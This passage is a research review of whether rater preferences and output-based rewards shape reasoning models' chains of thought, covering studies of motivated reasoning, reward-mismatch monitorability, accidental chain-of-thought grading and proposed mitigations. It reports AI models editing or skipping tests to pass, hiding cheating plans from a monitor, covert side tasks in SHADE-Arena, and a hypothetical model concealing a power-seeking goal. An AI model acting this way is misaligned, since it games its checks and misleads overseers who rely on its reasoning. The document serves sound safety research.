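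The changes were modest, perhaps because the training pressure faded. The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 steps. Once every response in a group earns the full reward, none is above average, so the update reinforces none of them. The researchers caution that they tested only one model and that it was hard to judge when a chain of thought really relied on an attribute.

### Rewards that conflict with later instructions

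Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used a training process closer to learning from preferences. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, to reason before answering. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the "chosen" and "rejected" examples for the next update. They repeated this for ten rounds.

In one setting, another copy of the same model supplied the scores, standing in for a human who wanted the chatbot to comply with harmful requests. In the other four, a program rewarded the model for recommending a certain kind of option, such as safe choices over risky ones or later payoffs over immediate ones. After training, the researchers gave the model a list of principles that conflicted with what it had learned.

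As training went on, the models followed these principles less often and increasingly misread them or played down their importance to justify the trained behaviour. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. They measured it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated each chain of thought from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, matching Gemini's rating on 27 and coming within one point on 46.

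They also looked for cases in which a small monitor recognised a violation from the answer alone but missed it after reading the chain of thought. The number of these cases rose over training in all five settings. That doesn't quite show that the reasoning became more persuasive, because the number of violations also rose, which gave the monitor more chances to be misled. With Gemini as the monitor, at most 2 violations out of about 60 cases were missed in this way, with no increase over training.

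The study suggests that preferences about outputs can change the character of the reasoning. In the four settings scored by a program, only the recommendation and the format affected the score, so no grader selected for persuasive reasoning. The paper describes its training as putting no direct pressure on the chain of thought, but does not say whether the model that scored harmful requests saw the chain of thought. No training run was repeated. In the main tests of the four program-scored settings, the prompt also asked the model to state its preferred answer before considering the principles, which invites justification after the fact. A more realistic prompt usually produced the same trend, but less smoothly.

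Yan and Hewitt studied rewards that contradict the prompt during training. They trained two copies of each model, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that did not. In the length task, the prompt set a word limit and the mismatched reward encouraged exceeding it. In the judging task, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the coding task, the reward went to programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

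The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and one from NVIDIA. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, used the instructions and the chain of thought to judge whether the model was pursuing some other aim. The score below is the share of the mismatched model's responses that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of the correctly trained model's responses that it did not flag, averaged over the three models.

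| Task | Unwanted behaviour, correct reward | Unwanted behaviour, mismatched reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

A monitor that flagged responses by tossing a coin would score 0.25. The monitor's scores were low mostly because it missed the behaviour, flagging only 18% of the responses that showed it. It raised few false alarms, so the low scores don't mean that the chains of thought carried no information.

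In the length task, some outputs were three times the limit even though the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it. In the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to a phrase such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to examine. In the judging task, the model rarely mentioned that it preferred Gemini, and a more capable monitor caught no more cases than a weaker one. A single biased verdict can look reasonable, and the bias becomes clear only across many verdicts, as in the loan study.

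Yan and Hewitt say that a mismatched reward "degrades" monitorability. More precisely, their results show that the model learned a new behaviour that its reasoning did not reveal. The model showed little of this behaviour before training, so the monitorability score could hardly have fallen from a high level.

The effect did not depend on the prompt contradicting the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score in the length task fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23. The largest model's score instead rose from 0.34 to 0.51, because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long response. Such a list makes a long output more likely, so conditional spillover could reinforce it, and a monitor may or may not detect that connection.

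### Output rewards that make reasoning more informative

Rewarding outputs does not always make reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for accuracy and correct formatting. They tested monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the rate at which the monitor correctly flagged a hint's influence by the rate at which it correctly raised no flag.

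During the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Between steps 300 and 800, results ranged from a further gain of 0.09 after training on all the kinds of data together to a loss of 0.04 after training on mathematics. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between early and later changes, because the study measured the early gain up to the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps and the later change from that same checkpoint.

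The effect on monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Tasks that required following precise instructions gave some of the largest gains, while science questions made the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning harder to monitor in some tests. Monitorability did not reliably improve when accuracy did.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and to more attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. A model that pays more attention to its prompt may mention a hint more often. That helps a monitor in this test but would not necessarily reveal a bias learned during training.

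Together with the loan study and Yan and Hewitt's results, this suggests that the effect depends on what earns the reward. When the model is rewarded for correct answers and has no reason to leave anything out, its reasoning can become more informative. The reasoning is more likely to become less informative when the reward penalises mentioning a subject in the output or favours something the model would not normally admit to.

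### When pressure on the reasoning does harm

In a framework from earlier research that Yan and Hewitt cite, a reward for the reasoning conflicts with a reward for the output if the text that earns the reasoning reward cannot describe the computation needed to earn the output reward. For example, a penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with a reward for code that passes its tests by cheating.

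Other pairs of rewards are compatible. A reward for reasoning in capital letters doesn't restrict which plans the model can describe, so the framework calls it orthogonal to the output reward. A reward for sound steps may help the model reach better answers, in which case the two rewards are aligned. In tests of the framework on a coin-flip tracking task and a task involving hidden flaws in code, monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted but not when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn.

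When raters' preferences reach the model through a reward on outputs alone, the reasoning gets no explicit reward, but spillover can act like a weak one. A preference for tidy steps or a friendly tone should do little harm, because a tidy chain of thought can still describe a plan to cheat. Raters' dislike of reading about the plan is more dangerous if cheating still earns a high score.

That combination needs two conditions that are hard to meet together. The output must show signs of cheating often enough for a CoT-blind reward model to learn the raters' dislike of it. The policy must then learn to cheat without those signs, or the reward model will penalise the cheating itself. If both conditions hold, the situation resembles the terminal experiments, in which the model continued a behaviour but stopped mentioning it in its output, and also mentioned it less in its reasoning.

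### How close these rewards are to raters' preferences

No known published experiment has followed the whole process from raters reading the reasoning to a change in a policy's chain of thought. The experiments above start with a reward that someone has already chosen, so they test only the last step.

None of these studies used human raters. Marks, Drori and their colleagues used hand-built penalties, while the loan study and Xiong and colleagues used fixed rules for correct answers. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were also formulas, though their judging task imitated a bias that might appear in preference data. Howe and Carroll came closest to using human preferences because they turned scores into chosen and rejected responses, but a program or another model did the rating. Those preferences were based only on the behaviour, not on how the reasoning read.

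A preference learned from raters is weaker and less consistent than a hand-built penalty, which applies every time the output contains the forbidden word. If only a fifth of the labels in the A/B example came from people who saw the reasoning, tidy reasoning would gain about 0.07 instead of 0.34. Differences in helpfulness or accuracy could easily outweigh that gain in any single comparison of responses.

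A small advantage can still have a large effect if it is always in the same direction and training continues long enough. In the 40,000-episode run, for example, talk of reading the checking program became rarer than in the shorter runs. But developers may limit training against learned preferences, as DeepSeek did with R1. The experiments therefore show that the last link can work, but they don't estimate how much raters' preferences would change the reasoning in an ordinary training run.

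### Other explanations for polished reasoning

Some models' chains of thought read much like their answers, with complete sentences and a helpful tone. This resemblance has several possible explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that preferences about outputs spilled over into the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues suggested could happen when training makes outputs look good to a preference model.

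The simplest explanation is that the style was there before reinforcement learning began. Most reasoning models first learn to follow instructions by imitating examples, so their reasoning starts out sounding like an assistant. Later training for correct answers may weaken this habit without removing it. DeepSeek's use of conversational examples to train R1 shows how directly imitation can set the tone of the reasoning.

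If rewards on outputs produced the polish, more reinforcement learning against preferences should increase it, whereas if imitation produced it, further training for correct answers should reduce it. A contributor to *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, an online discussion, quotes research that found frequent illegible reasoning in every outcome-trained model it tested except Claude. This finding fits the second prediction and counts against the idea that rewards on outputs always make reasoning more polished. It doesn't rule out spillover from preferences, however, because training for correct answers is different from training against human preferences.

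Claude's exception may have its own causes. Another contributor to the discussion points out that Anthropic put some pressure on the reasoning of its earlier models, and suggests that it trained later models on examples those models had written. The later models could then pick up a style even after the pressure had ended. The contributor calls this a guess, and became less sure that users usually see the raw reasoning. If a second model summarised it, some of the polish could come from the summariser.

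Developers may also grade chains of thought by accident, as Redwood Research described in the training of several Claude models. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?* shows how easily this can mislead outsiders. Its author persuaded Claude to reason in Spanish, and to think about cute animals until it got a mathematics problem wrong. The post took this obedience as a sign that training on outputs had shaped the reasoning. An update now attributes most of the results to models being accidentally trained on their chains of thought.

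A model may also fail to distinguish between thinking and answering. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the research note argued that spillover is to be expected if the model treats both as parts of a single response, and suspected that a model as small as Qwen3-4B does so. Weak separation strengthens parametric spillover rather than replacing it as an explanation. It could also produce polished reasoning without any reward, since a model that has learned to write polished answers would write its reasoning the same way from the start.

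OpenAI found that current reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought when asked to, and that their control declines with longer reasoning and more post-training. A model that treated its reasoning as just another part of the answer should follow such instructions easily. This suggests that heavily trained reasoning models may be less prone to spillover than the small models in most of the experiments, as Korbak expected. But OpenAI also found more control in larger models, and following an instruction about reasoning differs from absorbing a habit from rewards on outputs. Drori and colleagues recommend that developers test frontier models directly, by training them in environments built to reveal spillover and by checking whether their existing safety training already causes it.

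## What happened when reasoning was graded directly

Developers have sometimes graded chains of thought directly, and the results help show what the much weaker pressure from raters could do. In an experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for thinking about cheating, and the model learned to hide its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally let automated graders read the reasoning in a small share of training, but any effects were too small to measure or hard to attribute.

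### A penalty for planning to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), first measured how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, they had the weaker GPT-4o check that model's coding work. Two tricks had spread to nearly every task: ending the program before all its tests had run, and raising an error that made the test software skip them. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%.

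The researchers then put such a monitor into the reward. They gave a less advanced model small codebases with failing tests and rewarded it when all the tests passed. They instructed the model not to change the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This definition missed other tricks, such as writing the expected results into the program, but editing the tests was the trick the model learned most easily.

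Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, GPT-4o could identify almost every case of cheating from the chain of thought alone. In a second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. The model then wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of it.

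OpenAI published an example from each run. The unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests, then skipped them. The penalised model wrote at length about why a counter was going up too early, briefly mentioned adapting the test, and then replaced the failing check with a line of code that does nothing.

The reward encouraged this because cheating earned the full reward when the model's reasoning looked innocent, but none when the model openly admitted it in its reasoning. The model could therefore gain by changing its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

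The penalty helped early in training. Baker and colleagues compared it with a filter, which left the unpenalised model's training unchanged. The filter discarded any solution that GPT-4o flagged and allowed up to 32 attempts. At first the penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the filtered one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the unpenalised model with the filter often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

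The researchers could see when the model started hiding its plans only because they had built the tasks to expose one kind of cheating. On ordinary tasks, a monitor might stop raising alarms because the model has stopped cheating or because it has stopped writing about it. A developer who uses a light penalty and hopes to stop before the model starts hiding its plans may therefore not know when to stop.

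The cheating was also simple enough to need little reasoning, and the monitor would have had a better chance of catching it with access to the model's edits. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated exploits to be harder to carry out without written reasoning, at least for now. The experiment is good evidence that strong pressure can produce concealment, but it is little help in judging how much weaker the pressure could be and still have that effect.

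Baker and colleagues also described one way raters' preferences can shape reasoning in March 2025, four months before Korbak and colleagues did. If users see the reasoning, even as a summary, and choose which output they prefer, any influence the reasoning has on their choice puts "implicit pressure" on the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues thought this pressure would probably do less harm than training against a monitor, but they did not test this. They also did not discuss a reward model that learns the preference without reading the reasoning.

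### Accidental grading at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science, technology and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

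In some of these cases, the code included reward models trained on preferences. This is similar to how raters' preferences shape reasoning, except that these reward models had access to the reasoning. A reward model trained on finished answers might apply the same standard to rough reasoning and penalize false starts or awkward phrasing. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

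An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning on a much smaller scale. Redwood Research puts the share at less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, and thinks the error could still have affected the model's behaviour because of that timing.

Anthropic revised its estimates in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the new figures and Anthropic's admission that it had repeatedly believed it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found more.

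| Model | Estimated share of episodes, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the later estimates count exposed episodes that the model was then trained on. thezvi treats the later estimates as lower bounds.

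Mythos Preview did show one worrying change in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without being detected. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains, and said the exposure had plausibly contributed. By August, according to thezvi's paraphrase, the company believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

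Other results from April fit that explanation less well. In a second test with secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. When another model tried to extract a password from it over a long conversation, it kept the secret about as well as Opus 4.5 and less well than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could have helped it on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic reported no comparison with a copy trained without the error, so the change can't be confidently attributed to the error.

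Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved mathematics problems equally well. The model was therefore probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. But a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out, so the test can't show whether training had taught the model to omit something.

The accidental grading may not be the main pressure on these models' reasoning. Anthropic starts training each model partly on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also filtered some of this imitation data with a process that could read the chain of thought. In Redwood Research's post on the incidents, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of pressure from training, but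 that the accidental grading is not the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so the effect of training on outputs carries over to their reasoning and matters more. He thinks such pressure mostly changes what a model writes down when it doesn't need to, and does little to help it solve hard problems without writing.

### Two tests at OpenAI

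In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs for graders that had received the reasoning. In May 2026, it reported finding such graders in the training of several GPT-5 series models.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the incident and OpenAI's evidence about its effects. The graders were language models that scored transcripts of the policy's work, and these scores helped determine the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

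OpenAI first tested whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores by comparing graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. Language models also change their scores when their instructions are reworded, so OpenAI measured how much disagreement to expect from rewording alone by comparing graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. The rate of agreement was about the same in both comparisons, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect.

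In its other test, OpenAI tracked a monitorability score over the affected part of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. This is better evidence than a steady score within one run, because other changes during training could hide a loss of monitorability. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

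### What the monitorability score measures

The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations. The paper uses three types of tests. Intervention tests work like the hint tests that Xiong and colleagues used. Process tests concern how the model reached its result, and outcome-property tests concern whether the result has some property of interest.

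Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the metric g-mean² because it is the square of a geometric mean. Like the scores used by Yan and Hewitt and by Xiong and colleagues, it multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that the monitor leaves unflagged.

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves 95% of the others unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Redwood Research found no major problem with the method.

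A score can stay steady even when something has disappeared from the reasoning, because it averages over the behaviours in the test suite. A model could stop mentioning something the tests never elicit without changing its score, and a rare case has little effect on the average even if the tests do elicit it. Suppose one in every thousand real cases involves a misaligned goal, and training makes a monitor miss all of those. In the example above, the score would fall from 0.855 to about 0.854.

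Random variation in the test results would easily hide a change that small. A model sometimes answers differently when asked the same question twice, which makes it hard to tell whether a hint changed its answer. Guan and colleagues therefore released a method for filtering out test items in which this noise dominates. Filtering makes the estimates more reliable, but it can't help with behaviour the tests don't cover.

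### Effects too small to measure

Redwood Research broadly agrees with OpenAI that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood says the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect on the graders, which had been a real possibility.

The remaining concern is an effect that neither test could detect. Redwood Research estimates that two CoT-blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time. If so, OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

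Redwood Research imagines a case in which the model's reasoning mentioned a misaligned desire for power in 0.1% of the responses that reached the affected grader. If the grader lowered the score only for these responses, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. The graders would still agree almost all the time, and the monitorability score might not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood Research gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or something similarly concerning.

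In this scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage, because the model would need to reason about it. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The model might also cause subtler harm that needed no written reasoning, and later models that learned from its outputs could inherit the problem.

Small shares matter because the training runs are large. In the example, the affected responses are 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 15 in a million, though the review's figure is ten times higher. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would put about 150 million tokens in these responses. The review argues that this might be more training than almost all research on how quickly monitorability declines has used. The corrected figure makes this less certain, and OpenAI treats the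 real size of the run as a commercial secret.

To turn a weak influence into an equivalent amount of training, Redwood Research assumes that pressure scales linearly. Suppose that a response's reward is

R = a + b

where b is the effect of the grader seeing the reasoning and a is everything else. In the basic policy-gradient update from the previous section, the reward multiplies the change in the weights, so halving b halves its contribution. What matters is how widely b varies compared with the whole reward. Under this assumption, training on N responses changes the reasoning about as much as training on

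N × (standard deviation of b / standard deviation of R)

responses in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward. If the ratio is 0.0001, a billion responses have the effect of 100,000.

In another of the review's examples, a grader mostly ignores the reasoning, but 1% of the time the reasoning changes its score by one point out of ten. The standard deviation of b is then √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1 points. If the scores as a whole have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is 0.05, and a million graded responses count as 50,000. The share of variance, a more familiar measure, is the square of that ratio, 0.25%, and would make the pressure look 20 times weaker.

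Redwood Research presents the linear rule as an estimate. The rule follows from the simplest form of policy-gradient training with small learning rates. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but says teams training frontier models probably know much more. The rule also leaves out opposing incentives, such as a reward for solving a task that requires the reasoning the grader dislikes.

The KL penalty would also limit the effect. The formula for the best policy under that penalty implies that a deduction of size d can lower the odds of a piece of reasoning by at most a factor of exp(d/β), however long training continues. With β at 0.1, an average deduction of 0.01 lowers the odds by about 10%, and a deduction of 1 lowers them by a factor of about 22,000. In a run with a substantial KL penalty, a grader that slightly disliked some common habit would therefore do little lasting harm,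 while a grader that always punished one rare kind of thought could nearly eliminate it. The second case is also harder to detect by measuring how often graders agree.

OpenAI ran separate experiments to measure the effect of more grading. It rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, and found that the training was not enough to change them. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than did the training of any affected model OpenAI had released. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But a model might stop mentioning bad goals much sooner than it would change its tone, and Redwood would like to see experiments on such rare statements.

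How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company showed Redwood Research an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. OpenAI's case looks very reasonable if the details it withheld support its conclusion. But according to the review, the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

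### From automated graders to human raters

OpenAI's accident, in which graders received the reasoning by mistake, is closer to how human raters influence reasoning than Baker and colleagues' deliberate penalty is. Baker and colleagues told their monitor to look for signs of cheating in the reasoning. Human raters who compare outputs are not usually looking for bad thoughts, and they may see the reasoning only because the interface displays it.

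OpenAI's comparison of graders could also serve as a model for an experiment on people, but its result does not carry over to them. Seeing the reasoning changed people's judgements in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's graders seem to have largely ignored it. Human raters also probably disagree with each other more than two versions of the same grader do, which would make a small effect even harder to find.

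The timing of the judgements makes a bigger difference. An automated grader scores each new chain of thought during training, so the score can change as soon as the policy's reasoning does. Human raters finish before the reward model is trained, and their influence is then fixed in the labels.

If the reward had ignored the chain of thought, the model that hid its cheating from GPT-4o would have gained nothing by hiding it, though training on its outputs could still have changed its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. The experiment by Baker and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how quickly raters' preferences could make a model conceal its plans.

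But raters' preferences may affect far more of the training than an accidental exposure, which affects only the tasks with the faulty grader and ends when the developer fixes that grader. Once a reward model has learned a preference, it applies that preference to every response it scores, and developers may reuse the same labels for later models.

Redwood Research's linear rule allows a rough comparison, using invented numbers, between raters who see the reasoning and a faulty grader. In the A/B example, when a fifth of the labels came from raters who saw the reasoning, tidy reasoning gained about 0.07 points. If half of the responses have tidy reasoning, this gain has a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the whole reward has a standard deviation of 1, a million responses would push towards tidiness as strongly as 35,000 responses rewarded for tidiness alone. If instead a faulty grader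 scored 1.5% of the million, and the reasoning affected its scores as in the ten-point example, the push would equal that of 750 such responses.

By this estimate, a weak preference applied throughout training can affect reasoning more than direct grading in a small share of training. The comparison depends on tidy reasoning being common and a good predictor of the output, while admissions of bad intent are usually rare and predict the output poorly.

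## Ways to prevent or detect the effect, and what they cost

The cheapest way to keep raters' reactions to reasoning out of a reward model is to hide the reasoning from them. Developers who want raters to see the reasoning can measure its effect in the labels and the reward model, or limit that effect during training. The costs of these methods are easier to estimate than the benefits, because nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

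### What raters see, and when

If raters see only the prompt and the final outputs, the reasoning can affect their choices only through its effect on those outputs. In the A/B example, each output would win half of its comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score them equally. Developers would have to hide summaries of the reasoning as well as the raw reasoning. They should also show both finished responses at once, because a rater who watches them arrive can see how long the model reasoned before each one and may mistake a long wait for care.

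Hiding the reasoning from raters doesn't stop spillover from their preferences about outputs. It also doesn't affect other graders that read the reasoning, or clicks from users who can read it. Raters also lose information about whether an answer is right. In the exam experiment, that information seemed to improve people's judgements modestly.

A developer could keep some of that information by asking each rater for two verdicts. The rater compares the outputs, and the software locks the choice before revealing the reasoning. The rater then says whether the reasoning would have changed the choice and reports any cheating that wasn't visible in the outputs. Only the first verdict goes into the reward model's training data.

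The second verdict probably understates the effect, since people who have just made a choice may be reluctant to reverse it. The first verdict may also be influenced by reasoning the rater saw in earlier comparisons. After fifty comparisons, a rater might have noticed that answers with a certain layout tend to follow careless reasoning, and start marking such answers down before seeing the reasoning behind them. Comparing these first verdicts with those of raters who never see reasoning would show whether this happens.

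Reading time is the larger drawback. Felder and colleagues cited an average of 15,000 tokens per chain of thought, which is roughly 11,000 words, or 45 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading both chains in a comparison would take about 90 minutes. A developer would therefore want to reveal the reasoning in only a small random share of comparisons, or use tasks that need less reasoning.

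### Marking the labels

Developers could record with each preference label whether the rater could see the raw reasoning, a summary or neither. If the interface hides the reasoning behind a button, they should also record whether the rater opened it. This takes little effort while they are collecting the labels but may be impossible afterwards.

The notes alone can't show what difference the reasoning made, because users who open a reasoning panel may choose differently from other users even without reading it. To measure the reasoning's effect, a developer needs to take a sample of response pairs and randomly assign different raters to judge each pair with or without the reasoning.

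The sample can be small if the effect is large. In the A/B example, seeing the reasoning raised A's win rate from 50% to 63.9%. About 200 independent comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% with the same reliability would take about 9,800 comparisons in each group, and more if the same raters supply many of the comparisons.

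Random sampling works poorly for the thoughts that matter most for monitoring, because they are rare. If one pair in 1,000 contains an admission of cheating, a developer would need about 200,000 pairs to find 200 with admissions. The developer would do better to search for those pairs, have raters judge more of them, and then weight the results to reflect how rare the pairs are.

### Comparing two reward models

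Once a developer has labels from raters who saw the reasoning and from raters who didn't, they can train a reward model on each set, without giving either model the reasoning, and compare the models' scores on new outputs. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the comparison should use the difference in score between responses to the same prompt. In the A/B example, the model trained on labels from raters who saw the reasoning scores A 0.57 higher than B, and the other model scores them equally.

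Redwood Research suggests a summary measure for OpenAI's automated graders that would also suit this comparison. The measure is the average difference in reward between graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of reward over training. If A and B are equally common and the standard deviation is 1, a gap of 0.57 means each output's score moves by nearly 0.3, which is large.

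Two reward models will disagree somewhat even if the raters ignored the reasoning. Training two models on different halves of the blind labels would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. If seeing the reasoning helps raters agree on which answer is better, the model trained on their labels will also score good and bad answers further apart, without favouring any style of reasoning. The developer should therefore put both models' scores on the same scale before comparing them.

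An average can still hide a small, consistent bias. The reward models don't see the reasoning behind each new output, but the developer does, and can check whether the model trained on exposed raters' preferences gives extra credit to outputs that followed tidy reasoning or avoided awkward admissions. Questions with known answers help explain any bias. Extra credit for right answers suggests that raters used the reasoning to find mistakes, while extra credit for wrong answers that followed fluent reasoning suggests that the reasoning persuaded them.

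This comparison tests whether the reward model has learned the raters' preferences, but not whether training against that model would change the policy's reasoning.

### Two changes to the training update

Drori and colleagues proposed two fixes for spillover in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They call the first reward targeting. Suppose that a response earns a task reward T, for example for passing tests, and a second reward P that depends on how its output reads. In the experiments P was a penalty, but it could also be the score of a reward model trained on raters' preferences. The ordinary update is

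(T + P) × ∇ log π(c | x) + (T + P) × ∇ log π(y | x, c)

Reward targeting removes P from the first term:

T × ∇ log π(c | x) + (T + P) × ∇ log π(y | x, c)

The task reward still reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers, but P now applies only to the output. In the A/B example, tidy reasoning would lose its advantage of 0.34, and the policy would still learn to write A. This blocks conditional spillover but not parametric spillover.

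The second fix, called "mind and face", blocks parametric spillover by having one model write the reasoning and another write the output. Using the two fixes together should block both kinds of spillover.

The combination worked well in two of the three settings. In the terminal task, it removed the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, it restored most of the expanded derivatives to the reasoning at the same training reward. In the task with hints, the monitor detected the hint about as often as without any penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. Each fix alone also preserved detection and lowered the reward in that task.

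The paper's abstract claims a Pareto improvement over regular training, which here means better monitorability without worse performance, or better performance without worse monitorability. This holds in two settings but not in the third. The training reward is the sum of the task reward and the output penalty, so a value near zero doesn't show whether the model stopped answering correctly or kept mentioning the hint in its output, either of which would be a serious drawback.

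Preference rewards would create a problem for reward targeting that these experiments did not have, because developers rely on raters mostly for work such as essays and advice, where T is missing. The reasoning would then get no training signal, so the model could not learn that planning an essay improves it. A developer might accept this if the model learns to reason well enough on mathematics and code. Separate models require the developer to train and run a second set of weights.

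A less invasive option is to measure monitorability during training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if it falls, developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the decline. This works whatever caused the decline, provided that the tests cover the behaviour that disappeared. But going back discards whatever else the model learned after that point and doesn't show whether raters were responsible.

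### Why an audit of the reward misses this effect

After Anthropic's accidental exposures, Redwood Research proposed checks for graders that read the reasoning. One is to inspect 100 random samples of the exact text that reward functions and reward models receive. If 8% of episodes are exposed, 100 samples have an over 99.9% chance of including at least one exposed episode. The chance falls to about 78% if 1.5% are exposed, as with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and to only 1% if one in 10,000 is. Redwood therefore suggests looking more closely at influential parts of training, such as the end.

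The other check can run automatically on far more samples. It takes a finished episode, changes the chain of thought, leaves everything else as it was, and computes the reward again. In symbols, it looks at

R(x, c′, y) − R(x, c, y)

where c′ is the altered reasoning. A difference larger than the grader's normal variation shows that the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood estimates, in what it calls wild speculation about Anthropic's internal processes, that noticing the April 2026 error should have taken a few person-hours, and that a somewhat reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

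A CoT-blind reward model passes this test no matter how much it has learned from raters who read the reasoning. It computes r(x, y), which does not include c, so the difference is always zero, as it would be for the reward model in the A/B example. Inspecting the model's inputs would also miss the raters' influence, as would a system like OpenAI's, which searches for graders that received the reasoning.

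Both checks would work on the raters. A developer could take 100 random labels and reconstruct the screen the rater saw for each one. That should also take only hours, if the rating software keeps the necessary records. To see whether the reasoning affected choices, the developer could show raters the same two outputs with different reasoning and count how often their preference changes. The altered reasoning has to suit the output, or raters may react to the mismatch. The developer could avoid this by sampling chains of thought until some lead to nearly the same answer, but that is practical only for short answers.

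### An experiment on the whole route

To find out whether raters' reactions travel all the way to a model's reasoning, researchers would have to vary what raters see and follow the consequences through training:

1. Sample pairs of responses from one policy and keep the reasoning behind each. Some tasks should allow a kind of cheating that the researchers can verify without reading the reasoning.
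2. Have two randomly assigned groups of raters judge every pair. One group sees only the outputs, and the other also sees the reasoning.
3. Train a CoT-blind reward model on each set of labels, with the same starting weights and settings.
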